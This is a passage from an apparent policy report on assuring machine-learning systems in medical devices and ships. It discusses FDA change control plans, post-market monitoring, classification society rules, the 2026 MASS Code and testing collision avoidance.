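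That correction is enough only if the developers learn nothing except whether each version passed, and stop at the first pass. If they can see which patients the network missed, they might add similar photographs to the training data, and the next version would do better on those patients than on the rest of the population. The score would rise even if the network had not improved for patients in general.

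The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. A separate team can hold the data and report only whether the model passed. Alternatively, the manufacturer can collect data from new patients for each update, which is more expensive but also keeps the test set current. Even a well-protected old test set may contain no photographs from the newest cameras. The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data.

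### Gradual drift from the device the FDA reviewed

A series of small changes could turn a device into something different from the one the FDA authorised. Suppose a system starts with 87% sensitivity and each update may lower it by up to 2 percentage points from the previous version. Two updates could reduce sensitivity to 83%, below the 85% goal that IDx agreed with the FDA, and five could reduce it to 77%.

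Comparing each version with the original prevents this, because the total loss cannot exceed the margin. That is why the FDA asks for both comparisons. But they protect only what the company measures, so a system could keep its overall sensitivity while becoming worse for a group of patients that nobody checks separately.

Drift could also spread from one product to the next through the 510(k) process, in which manufacturers compare new devices with existing ones, called predicates. Congress addressed part of this problem in section 515C, which requires a manufacturer whose predicate has a change control plan to compare its device with the predicate as it was before any changes under the plan.

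This protection no longer applies if a company makes several changes under its plan and later obtains a new 510(k) for the modified device, because that version can serve as a predicate. The company has to summarise the earlier changes in its submission and describe how the device now performs, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate. A weakness that got through the company's own tests could therefore become part of the standard for later products.

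The FDA also does not see the test results for each update before release. The manufacturer runs the tests, keeps the records and decides whether the new version has passed. A plan could put an outside firm in charge of the results, as the IDx-DR trial did, but the FDA's guidance does not require this.

A frozen model may become less accurate as cameras, patients and medical practice change. With a plan, the manufacturer must set its targets before it knows the results, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards. These are good reasons to have a plan, but a plan does not make up for testing the model on too few patients.

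### What monitoring can detect after release

Because the FDA doesn't examine each new version before release, it expects manufacturers to monitor how their devices perform in use. For the modification protocol, it asks how the company will track harm under different versions and notice worse performance in a subgroup, and whether it can restore an earlier version. Ballard Spahr's summary of the 2025 guidance also mentions rollback plans. Each new version needs a new unique device identifier, which makes it easier to link a problem to the right software version.

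Reports of harm are still weak evidence about a model. A doctor might report that a patient lost some sight a year after a negative result. The network may have missed the disease, the disease may have developed afterwards, the photographs may have been poor, or the patient may have had glaucoma, which the system does not look for. To find out, somebody would have to examine the original photographs and know which version of the network had analysed them.

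The number of reports is weak evidence of how often the system fails, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. If reports rise from five to ten after an update, the new version may be worse, or twice as many clinics may be using it. Some wrong diagnoses do not meet the legal definition of an adverse event, so the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track them separately. Recalls are also weak evidence of how often the model fails, because a company may recall a device over a programming error or a faulty part unrelated to the model.

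Measuring performance directly is more informative but difficult for a screening test. Patients with a positive result see an eye doctor, who checks whether it was right. Most patients with a negative result don't get this exam, so the clinic doesn't learn which of them have the disease. The manufacturer could therefore detect a rise in false alarms fairly quickly while missing a fall in sensitivity.

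At a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, about 3.4% of patients who test negative would have it if the system were as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial. An update that reduced sensitivity by 2 percentage points would raise this to about 3.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, specialists would have to regrade photographs from about 8,000 patients with negative results. A large manufacturer could do this, but a small group of clinics would need a long time to see that many patients, and much longer to see that many in each subgroup. Monitoring is therefore better at catching large failures than the small losses in accuracy that an acceptance rule is meant to prevent.

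### The EU and the UK

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider defined a change in advance and documented it for the first conformity assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Medical devices must also meet the EU's separate device rules. Under these, a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of devices it has assessed.

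The FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator, the MHRA, jointly published principles for change control plans in 2023. The principles describe a good plan but do not give plans the legal effect that section 515C gives them in the United States. American and British officials are discussing rules for generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

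### Generative AI

A plan works best when the manufacturer can list a few changes and test each one. That is harder for a device built on a large language model, which may accept almost any question and answer it differently each time. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that changes to such a device could involve its underlying model, prompts, guardrails or the way it retrieves information. If another company supplies the underlying model, the manufacturer may not control when that model changes.

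In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of generative AI-enabled devices before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy, and comments are due by 19 October 2026.

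If the FDA asked for less evidence before sale, patients could use helpful devices sooner. But monitoring would then have to detect errors that clinics often miss, even when a screening test has only two possible results.

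## Ships: classification rules for onboard software and for AI

Three kinds of organisation write and enforce safety rules for ships, whereas the FDA both writes requirements for medical devices and decides whether a company may sell one. Governments negotiate treaties, such as the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) convention, at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The flag state, the country that registers a ship, turns those treaties into national law and enforces them. Classification societies such as DNV, Bureau Veritas and Lloyd's Register write detailed technical rules for hulls, machinery and onboard systems. Their surveyors check ships against these rules during construction and in service, and many flag states also authorise the societies to do official inspections.

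Shipyards and owners choose and pay their classification society, so a society with stricter rules could lose customers. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) reduces the pressure to loosen rules by issuing unified requirements, which set a minimum for its members' own rules. For example, PRS, the Polish society, publishes its own version of the requirement for onboard software.

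Cybersecurity is an example of how the IMO gives general guidance and IACS adds technical requirements. IACS's *Cyber Systems Position Paper* (2024) cites an IMO resolution that encourages flag states to make sure shipping companies manage cyber risks. The IMO's guidelines are high-level, according to ABS's *Maritime Cybersecurity*, and IACS later issued two more detailed unified requirements. AI has not gone through the same steps. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found no international maritime regulations specifically on AI as of January 2025, although the IMO's code for autonomous ships followed in 2026. For a machine-learning component in the engine room, the main requirements are still the classification societies' general software rules.

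### Three categories of onboard system

Suppose a company trains a model to predict faults in a ship's diesel engine from its temperatures, pressures and vibration. The first version alerts the engineers, who decide what to do, and a later version stops the engine automatically. *A Survey on Data-Driven Fault Diagnostic Techniques for Marine Diesel Engines* (2024) warns that a fault in the main engine could lead to a collision. Papers such as *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures* (2026) address the problem.

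The unified requirement for such software is UR E22, IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023). The current revision applies to ships whose construction contracts date from 1 July 2024 or later. It excludes systems that come under treaty rules, such as the navigation and radio equipment that SOLAS requires. E22 sorts the rest by what a failure could do to people, the ship or the environment:

| Category | Effect of a failure | Examples in E22 |
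|---|---|---|
| I | No dangerous situation | Diagnostics, maintenance support, closed-circuit television |
| II | Could eventually lead to danger | Alarm and safety systems for propulsion machinery, fuel treatment |
| III | Could immediately lead to danger or catastrophe | Propulsion control, steering control, electric power |

The examples are only guidance, because the category depends on the particular ship. The advisory version of the fault predictor is a diagnostic system, so it would normally be in category I. But if the owner cancelled routine inspections because the model had found no faults, a missed fault could eventually endanger the ship, so the system would belong in category II.

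The automatic version belongs in category II or III. E22 lists safety systems for propulsion machinery under category II. But on a single-engine ship, a false alarm in a narrow channel could immediately leave the ship unable to manoeuvre, which fits the definition of category III. A second, independent engine would make category II easier to justify.

### Who does what, and which tests the surveyor watches

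E22 assigns duties to three parties. The supplier develops the system. The systems integrator, normally the shipyard, decides each system's category and makes the ship's systems work together. Once the ship is in service, the owner becomes the integrator unless it appoints someone else. A shipping company may therefore be responsible for managing changes to a model that it did not train and cannot inspect.

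For categories II and III, the supplier needs a quality management system and must send the society a description of the system for approval. This covers its purpose, category, main performance characteristics, connections to other systems and response to failures. The supplier tests the system internally, and the surveyor then watches three further tests:

1. In the factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates normal operation and the response to failures, usually on the hardware that will go on the ship.
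2. In the system acceptance test, the integrator checks the installed system on board with the real machinery.
3. In the integration test, the integrator checks that the ship's systems work together, including when one of them fails.

The society approves the programme for each of these tests beforehand. For category I, it normally checks nothing, but it can ask for information to confirm the category.

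E22 requires the same documents and witnessed tests for categories II and III, which differ only in a few technical rules. For example, a category III system may not use a wireless data link unless the society specially considers it. Scrutiny therefore increases most between categories I and II, when the fault predictor goes from advising the crew to controlling the engine.

### How little E22 requires about the inside of the software

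E22 requires suppliers to follow recognised development standards, such as IEC 61508, and to have procedures for verifying code. But its minimum requirement for verifying software is black-box testing, in which the tester changes the inputs and observes the outputs without needing to know how the software works. Code reviews and static analysis appear only as guidance. E22 sets no target for structural coverage and does not require the supplier to trace each requirement to the code, whereas DO-178C requires both from Level C upwards.

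A neural network fits into E22 more easily than into DO-178C, because black-box tests work the same way on learned and hand-written software. But E22 has little to make up for the missing evidence about how the software works internally. It contains nothing specific to machine learning, such as requirements for representative training data, accurate labels, separate test data or a minimum detection rate. A supplier could train the fault predictor on one type of engine, sell it for another and still produce every document E22 requires.

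A careful surveyor could use the general requirements to ask about these things. The system description must state the main performance characteristics, which for a fault predictor should include how many faults it misses. The supplier must also verify that any "parameterization" is correct and complete. IACS defines this as tuning a system by changing its parameters, and those could arguably include a network's weights. But Dmitriev and colleagues considered such a check impossible for a large network.

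The witnessed tests also provide limited evidence about accuracy. If the surveyor watches the model detect 30 out of 30 simulated faults, then by the 3/*p* rule this shows only that the model misses fewer than about 10% of faults like those in the simulator. For a conventional alarm that sounds when oil pressure falls below a limit, a few tests on either side of the limit are much more informative, because engineers know how the alarm behaves at pressures between those tested.

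### Retraining the model on a ship in service

E22's rules on software changes are fairly strict, and most of them work for a learned component. Before changing a system, the responsible organisation must analyse the impact and decide which tests to repeat and whether the change needs the society's approval. It must be able to restore the previous version, and must record each change with its version number and test results. After installation, it must confirm that the change had the intended effect and run regression tests to check that nothing else got worse.

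For a retrained network, "nothing else" covers every fault the model is supposed to detect. A supplier that adds examples of worn bearings to the training data also has to check that the model still detects leaking fuel injectors. E22 does not specify how much evidence is enough. The FDA's change control plans require manufacturers to set the pass mark before retraining, but under E22 the supplier and integrator can set it as part of each impact analysis.

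The classification society generally checks the change records at the ship's annual survey, unless a change needed approval in advance. A supplier that retrains its model every month could install a dozen versions between surveys.

### DNV's recommended practices: claims, evidence and updates

DNV, a Norwegian classification society, has published two recommended practices (RPs) that deal with some of these gaps. DNV-RP-0671 covers whole systems that contain AI, and DNV-RP-0665 covers machine-learning applications in any industry. A company has to follow a recommended practice only if a contract or another rule requires it.

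GlobalSpec's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists RP-0671 as a 73-page framework for increasing confidence in a system and showing that it meets requirements specific to its use. The result is an assurance case, which works like a safety case but can also cover matters such as privacy and fairness. DNV's *AssuranceOps* divides the work into four steps, which for the fault predictor might look like this:

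1. **Define the basis.** The developers describe the engine, sensors, model and crew, and write the first claims. One might be that "the model does not make engineers slower to respond to the ordinary alarms".
2. **Plan the work.** They decide what evidence each claim needs, and concentrate on the claims with the most uncertainty and the worst consequences.
3. **Substantiate the claims.** They collect the evidence, which here would include trials with engineers as well as tests of the model.
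4. **Evaluate the risks.** They judge whether the evidence justifies the claims, and change the system if it does not.

The claim about the ordinary alarms is about the crew, so testing the model's accuracy can't establish it. The main benefit of looking at the whole system is that it covers claims like this one. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's operator was supposed to compensate for the software's weaknesses but had stopped watching the road.

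Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, explains how several companies can share the work. Each produces an assurance module for its own part, and "contracts" between the modules keep them consistent. The sensor maker might guarantee that its temperature readings are accurate to within 2 °C, and the model's developer might claim a detection rate that depends on this. If the owner later fits a cheaper sensor, everyone can see which claim needs new evidence. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), assurance cases in industry easily become cluttered with unimportant detail, and dividing them into modules is meant to prevent this.

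RP-0665 deals more directly with the model. According to DNV's *AI training course*, its subjects include data management, risk management, the machine-learning life cycle, performance, robustness, security and human oversight. GlobalSpec shows that the practice also refers to separate DNV documents on data quality and sensors. These matter for an engine because a slowly drifting temperature sensor can give the model readings similar to those from an engine that is slowly overheating.

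DNV (2023) argued that AI needs a different approach because a conventional certificate lasts three to five years, while each new data point could invalidate an AI system's certificate, though this applies only to a model that keeps learning in service. Even if the model is frozen, the engine ages and the owner may switch fuels. DNV's more practical advice is to review the assurance case whenever something relevant changes, such as the model, a sensor or the operating conditions. DNV (2026) also calls for real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence.

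DNV expects the modular approach to avoid costly recertification, because developers need to repeat only the work that a change affects. That should work well for the parts around a neural network, since the evidence about the sensors and the shutdown valve still applies after retraining. But the developers have to test the whole network again.

RP-0671 sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for the AI. Like UL 4600, it leaves the developer to justify what level of safety is enough, so two suppliers could follow it properly and choose very different detection rates. Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, a summary of RP-0671, adds that the document does not offer legal advice on complying with regulations.

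### Bureau Veritas' guidance note

Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, published its guidelines in October 2025 and gives predicting engine failures as one example of machine learning. They are also recommendations, but they are more specific than DNV's framework about what a surveyor should see. They list 18 documents, which cover how the system will operate, its risks, data, model development, validation, monitoring and maintenance.

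The data documents cover much of what E22 omits. The developer should record each data set's source, the reason for choosing it and its possible biases, and should keep the training data separate from the test data. The deployer, the company that operates the system, should then validate the system on data from real use. This step would probably reveal whether a supplier had trained the fault predictor on data from the wrong type of engine.

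The deployer also sets acceptance limits for performance in service, but Bureau Veritas can reject them. For example, it might consider a maximum error rate of 30% too high. A sample log for a navigation system uses a limit of 8%, but the right limit depends on the application. If the engine model made a decision every minute and was wrong 8% of the time, it would make about 115 errors a day. Nearly all would be false alarms, because the engine is healthy most of the time.

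The guidelines recommend a new approval when a change affects the system's operational context, which includes its functions and its operational design domain. Letting the fault predictor stop the engine would require a new approval, because that is a new function. Retraining it for the same purpose would not necessarily require one, although the new version should be evaluated and validated again.

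But the guidelines do not cover integrating a learned component into a larger system, and the automatic version's main hazard comes from its connection to the engine controls. An owner would need DNV's system-wide approach, or something similar, for that part of the argument.

### From advice to automatic shutdown

| | Advice to the crew | Automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Category under E22 | Normally I | II or III, depending on the ship |
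| Society's checks under E22 | Normally none | System description, three witnessed tests, change records |
| Bureau Veritas automation degree | A1: the system makes recommendations | A3: the system acts without approval and informs the operator |
| Likely result of a false alarm | An unnecessary inspection | Loss of propulsion |
| Likely result of a missed fault | The ordinary alarms still work, but the crew may react late | Engine damage, if the model has replaced the ordinary protection |

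More autonomy does not always mean more risk. The summary of RP-0671 notes that an AI component may do a task faster or better than a person, and some engine faults cause serious damage before an engineer can respond. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the conventional shutdowns, such as the one for low oil pressure, and let the model act only in addition to them. If the model missed a fault, the ship would then be no worse protected than before, provided the crew did not rely on the model. The main new hazard would be a false shutdown.

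The designers must also decide what happens when the model stops receiving data. Stopping the engine protects it but may endanger the ship. Bureau Veritas recommends an automatic response to missing data but leaves the choice to the deployer. E22 is more specific about data links and requires that a single failure in one must not cause the loss of a category III function. So if propulsion is in category III, the engine has to keep running when the link to the model breaks.

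To measure how often the model would stop the engine by mistake, the supplier can run it in the background and record when it would have acted. Suppose the engine runs for 6,000 hours a year and the owner will accept one false shutdown in that time. By the 3/*p* rule, the supplier would need 18,000 hours without a false shutdown to show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit. Ten ships could collect those hours in 75 days of continuous running, but they would also need to cover the relevant seasons, fuels and loads. At one decision a minute, the limit is one false shutdown in 360,000 decisions. Even a model that was right 99.9% of the time could produce more than one false shutdown a day if its errors were independent.

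Missed faults are much harder to measure because serious faults are rare. To show that the model misses fewer than 10% of bearing failures, the supplier would need about 30 real failures with no misses. If each engine had one such failure every 20 years, 100 single-engine ships would take six years to produce 30. Engineers can simulate failures instead, and *On Using Machine Learning to Early Detect Catastrophic Failures* cites a simulator based on the thermodynamics of the engine. But as with SMIRK, a simulator includes only the effects its developers modelled.

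The supplier can test each new version of the model on recordings of real faults, so retraining does not mean waiting another six years. But those recordings are also the most useful training data, and the supplier cannot use the same ones for both training and testing. Good recordings become even harder to obtain after the automatic version goes into service, because once the model has stopped an engine, nobody can observe whether the fault would have developed. Engineers then have to inspect the engine for damage to find out whether the shutdown was necessary.

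## Ships: the 2026 code for autonomous ships and learned collision avoidance

A model that can shut down an engine replaces one decision by the crew, but software on an autonomous ship may also keep the lookout and steer clear of other vessels. Treaties such as SOLAS are written on the assumption that people on board will do this work. To address this, the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026. The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code has applied since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary, and each flag state decides whether to use it.

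### Which ships the code covers

The code applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of SOLAS. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships in non-commercial service are exempt. The IMO also invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

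A ship can come under the code even with a crew on board, because the code applies to individual functions. If software navigates a container ship while engineers run the engine room, the code covers the navigation. An automated ship counts as autonomous in the IMO's sense only if the technology supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do, and the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The code also covers remote operations centres, from which people control or supervise ships.

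### Goals instead of fixed limits

The code is a goal-based standard. One part sets principles for every autonomous ship on subjects such as risk assessment, software and staffing. Another sets goals for nine areas, including navigation, connectivity and fire safety. Each goal has functional requirements and, in most areas, more specific "expected performances".

The code's functional requirement for lookout is to maintain adequate situational awareness. One expected performance is that the system continuously monitors all the information necessary for safe navigation. The code does not specify how far away the system must detect another vessel or how often it may miss one. Its general benchmark is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship.

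This approach works for any combination of radar, cameras and software. But like UL 4600, it leaves the hardest decisions to the people applying it. Here, the company and the flag state must agree on the criteria for each ship.

### Operating limits and fallback states

Each autonomous system needs an operational design domain (ODD), which might include a maximum wave height and a minimum visibility. The whole ship needs an "operational envelope", which combines these limits with the ship's own capabilities, its area of operation and the division of work between people and software. One of the code's examples is a limit on the number of ships within six nautical miles.

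The two sets of limits are separate because a ship can often continue safely after one system reaches its limit. The following table applies the code's terms to a hypothetical ship with cameras and radar.

| Situation | Term in the code | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fog blinds the cameras, but the radar is good enough for this route | Degraded state | The ship continues within its operational envelope |
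| The radar then fails, so the ship can no longer navigate safely | Fallback state | The ship follows a planned response, such as slowing down and holding its position |
| The ship drifts towards rocks and the planned response is not enough | Beyond the fallback state | The operators activate a contingency plan |

The system should be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD. This is fairly easy if the limit is a wind speed, which an instrument can measure, but difficult for a learned detector if the limit depends on what the training images contained, as it was for SMIRK's anomaly filter.

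The company must define the fallback responses in advance and be able to test them. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state at all times. A response that is safe in open water could be dangerous in a harbour. A driverless car can often stop at the side of the road, but a ship that stops its engine drifts with the wind and current and may block a channel.

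### Approval in five steps

The code describes an approval process between the company and the flag state:

1. **Preliminary design.** The company describes how the ship will operate and does a high-level risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary approval.** It submits a fuller risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and software, a list of departures from existing rules and a plan for testing.
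3. **Testing.** It tests individual systems, usually with some simulation, and then the full-scale ship.
4. **Final approval.** It shows how the evidence meets the agreed criteria. The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, then surveys the ship and issues a safety certificate.
5. **Operation.** If a change alters how the ship operates, the company repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment.

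These steps can overlap. A flag state may issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship operate during the full-scale tests, for a limited time and in a limited area. The company must first have tested the individual systems, and the flag state must have accepted any simulation results. The company should also add safeguards for the test period, such as a mode of operation different from the final one.

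The test plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states. The code recommends simulations or model tests before the full-scale trial, but states that simulation-based testing should not replace full-scale testing. It does not specify how many encounters or hours a full-scale test should include.

### Software principles without machine learning

The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) presents the code as a way to bring "AI-enabled" ships safely into global shipping. But the code's chapter on software does not mention AI or machine learning. The IMO intended the code to be technology-neutral, so the chapter sets eight principles for all software on these ships, including reliability, robustness, accountability and human control.

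Some of the principles are difficult to apply to a neural network. Under the code, software should be transparent and explainable for all its decisions, but nobody can explain an individual detection by reading the network's weights. The code's only sentence on bias is that developers should prevent unintended bias. A detector that recognises European fishing boats better than Asian ones has such a bias, but the code has no test that would reveal it.

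Other provisions are more useful. The transparency principle covers data sources, so a flag state could use it to ask where the training images came from. Ships must keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. After a near miss, investigators could use the records to find out whether the system failed to detect the other vessel or detected it and chose the wrong manoeuvre.

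Companies may use existing standards to show that they follow the principles. The code refers them to IEC 61508 and the classification societies' UR E22, neither of which was written for learned components. DNV's recommended practices would fill some of the gaps, but the chapter does not refer to them.

### The master's responsibility

Every ship under the code must have a human master, who remains responsible for it even when software is navigating. The master can work from a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but must be on the ship if anyone else is. Different masters may take charge during a voyage, but only one at a time.

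The master must have the means to intervene, and must approve the voyage plan and any changes to it. Crew and remote operators must always be able and prepared to take over from the software. They must also get "ample time" and enough information to understand the situation before taking over.

The code defines an autonomous process as one that determines control actions without human intervention, yet it requires human oversight throughout. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees this as a contradiction and therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Her analysis uses an advanced draft, but both provisions are also in the final text.

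The two can be compatible, because software can navigate without help while a person remains ready to step in. The more serious problem is that the person may not be ready. Uber's operator in Tempe had the same duty, and remote operators get less practice as a ship's software improves. The code says that watchkeeping duties should keep people attentive, but does not explain how.

### Disputes and the road map to binding rules

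The committee's members disagreed about responsibility, staffing and timing. According to IMO, one view was that the code should stress liability, possibly including strict liability for more autonomous ships, which would make an owner pay for damage even if no one proved fault. The Cook Islands was concerned about seafarers' jobs, especially in developing countries. Other delegations warned against rules that would obstruct new technology.

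Another dispute was about STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping. The code allows a flag state to treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the convention's watchkeeping rules can apply to people ashore. One delegation argued that there was not yet enough experience to decide this, but the working group kept the provision.

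Delegations also asked whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates, and the final text gives this task to the flag state. This matters to a country whose waters become the test area, because another government may have judged the evidence. Friedman also notes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea describes pollution as something humans cause, so it is unclear how the convention would apply if a ship caused a spill without human intervention.

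The IMO plans to gather evidence during an "experience-building phase" before it makes the code binding:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The committee develops a framework for collecting data |
| 2028 | Work begins on the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | The committee adopts the mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

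Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the date, which the IMO may revise later. The group had already run out of time to discuss the framework for collecting data, so the voluntary code came into effect before the committee had agreed on what experience to record.

### Why the collision rules resist specification

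Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship must obey the same collision regulations as any other ship, a 1972 international convention known as the COLREGs. Some of these rules are easy to turn into software requirements. For example, Rule 14 requires two power-driven vessels that meet head-on with a risk of collision to both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.

It is hard to decide when and how much to turn. Rule 8 requires action in "ample time" and with due regard to "good seamanship". A change of course should be large enough for the other vessel to notice, and the ships must pass at a safe distance. The rule gives no numbers for the timing, the size of the turn or the distance, because the right numbers depend on the circumstances. Two ferries in a harbour may safely pass at a distance that would be too close for two tankers in the open sea.

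Rule 2 makes a complete specification even harder to write. It requires seafarers to take any precaution that ordinary good practice calls for, and allows them to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. A program could therefore follow every other rule and still break this one. Under Rule 17, a vessel with right of way must normally keep its course and speed, but may act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not giving way. An experienced officer judges when that moment has come, and a court may review that judgment after a collision.

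Developers who train a network on recorded voyages still have to decide what counts as ample time, both to separate good examples from bad ones and to score the trained system. The recordings show what officers did, including bad habits that happened not to cause an accident.

### A head-on encounter in numbers

Suppose an autonomous ship and another ship are heading straight for each other, each at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). The distance between them shrinks at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. If the autonomous ship detects the other at 3 nautical miles, it has six minutes before they collide.

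For this encounter, the developers could replace "ample time" and "safe distance" with a measurable requirement:

*When another power-driven vessel approaches head-on, the ship must turn at least 30° to starboard, early enough to pass at least half a mile away even if the other vessel does not turn.*

The 30° and half-mile figures are illustrative and do not come from the COLREGs. A 30° turn is easy for the other crew to notice, and the last condition covers a vessel that breaks the rules.

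The requirement determines the latest moment for the turn. If both ships have the same speed and only one turns, by an angle *θ*, it moves relative to the other along a line at half that angle to its original course. If the ships are a distance *D* apart when the turn is complete, the closest they will come is:

*d* = *D* × sin(*θ*/2)

For a 30° turn and a passing distance of half a mile, *D* is 0.5 / sin(15°), or about 1.93 miles. The table gives the result for other turns, ignoring the ship's sideways movement while it turns.

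| Turn to starboard | Distance by which the turn must be complete | Time after detection at 3 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 2.88 miles | 14 seconds |
| 30° | 1.93 miles | 2 minutes 8 seconds |
| 45° | 1.31 miles | 3 minutes 23 seconds |
| 60° | 1.00 mile | 4 minutes |

A large ship takes time to turn. If a 30° turn takes a minute, the ships close another half mile during the turn, so the order to turn must come within about 68 seconds of detection. In those 68 seconds the system has to confirm that the object is a ship, estimate its course and choose a manoeuvre. If its confidence is low and it alerts a master ashore, the master has to understand the situation in whatever time is left. That would hardly be "ample time", the phrase the MASS Code uses for taking over control.

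Detection range therefore matters. If the system detects the other ship at 2 miles instead of 3, it has only 8 seconds to complete a 30° turn, which is impossible for a large ship. It would have two minutes to complete a 60° turn, but a narrow channel may not have room for one, and the turn could put the ship in the path of a third vessel. The company could also lower the ship's speed limit in poor visibility. At 10 knots, with the other ship still at 15, the two ships would close a 3-mile gap in 7.2 minutes instead of 6 minutes.

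The requirement is also wrong for some encounters. No ship could meet it in a channel less than half a mile wide, for example. The developers therefore need different numbers for different waters and a rule for choosing between them. They must also justify each number to the flag state.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Even with measurable requirements, there are too many possible encounters to test one by one. An encounter described by five quantities, such as the other ship's speed, course and starting position, has 3.2 million combinations if each quantity has 20 possible values. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need about a year to run them all.

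Torben and colleagues (2022) proposed a more selective method in *Automatic Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Ships Using Gaussian Processes and Temporal Logic*. They write each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", so "the ships must always stay at least half a mile apart" becomes a formula that a computer can check.

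The formula produces a score as well as a pass or fail. For the half-mile requirement, the score is the smallest distance between the ships during the encounter, in miles, minus 0.5. If the smallest distance is 0.62 miles, the score is +0.12, and if it is 0.41 miles, the score is −0.09. A negative score means the system fails. A low positive score is a near miss, which suggests that similar encounters are worth testing.

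A Gaussian process, a statistical model, then uses the completed simulations to predict the scores of encounters not yet simulated, with an uncertainty for each prediction. If it predicts a score of 0.30 for one encounter, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a failure there is very unlikely. If it predicts 0.20 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the chance of failure is about 9%. The second encounter is therefore a better use of the next simulation. The program runs it, updates the model and chooses again. It stops when it finds a failure or when the model gives a high enough probability that the system passes throughout the chosen range.

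Torben and colleagues tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel, which was required to keep a safe distance, complete its mission and follow the COLREGs. They could verify requirements in a feasible time, and they found failures that would have been difficult to find by hand or by testing every combination.

The confidence this search provides depends on its statistical model. A Gaussian process normally assumes that similar encounters have similar scores, but collision avoidance can change abruptly. A small change in the other ship's position may make the system turn to starboard instead of holding its course. The search could therefore miss a narrow band of failures between two tested encounters. The result also covers only the quantities that the testers varied, so a result for a small, fast vessel may not hold for a large cargo ship, which turns and stops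 much more slowly.

More importantly for learned perception, testing the collision-avoidance system's decisions does not test its detector. If the simulator gives the system the exact position of every vessel, it can pass every test and still hit a boat that its detector would have missed. Simulated camera images would test the detector too, but with the same weakness as in SMIRK's safety case.

### What trials at sea can measure

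Japan told the committee about full-scale trials under way in the second stage of its MEGURI 2040 project, which uses four vessels and two remote operations centres to prepare for the commercial use of autonomous ships. IMO's account gives the aims of the trials but no detection rates, so it does not show how well learned perception works at sea.

Suppose that in a trial of this size, each of four ships meets five vessels a day that its system must detect in time to avoid. The ships would have 3,000 encounters in 150 days. If the system detected every vessel in time, and the encounters were independent, the company could use the 3/*p* rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one vessel in 1,000.

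But most of those encounters would be with vessels that are easy to detect. If only one in 200 involved a small boat without lights, the trial would include 15 of them. Even if the system detected all 15, the trial would show only that it misses fewer than about 20% of such boats.

Counting the misses is difficult too. The easiest check is to compare the detector's output with AIS, a radio system that ships use to broadcast their identity and position. SOLAS requires AIS on passenger ships and most large cargo ships, but many small boats do not carry it. A trial that relied on AIS would measure only how well the cameras detect vessels that are already detectable by radio. To count the missed kayaks and small fishing boats, the company would need human lookouts or people to review the recordings afterwards.

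### What a flag state would still need for a learned detector

A company could follow the whole approval process and still not give the flag state enough evidence to judge a learned detector. The following table lists the main gaps.

| Subject | What the code provides | What the flag state would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A requirement for "adequate" situational awareness | The range at which the system detects each type of vessel, by day, at night and in bad weather |
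| Missed vessels | A general risk assessment | The share of vessels missed throughout an encounter, not just in single images |
| Backup sensors | Redundancy and fault tolerance | How often the cameras and radar miss the same vessel |
| Data | Transparency about data sources | Evidence that the images represent the route, and that the test images are independent of the training images |
| Pass mark | The safety expected of a conventional ship | How often a human lookout misses the same kinds of vessel |

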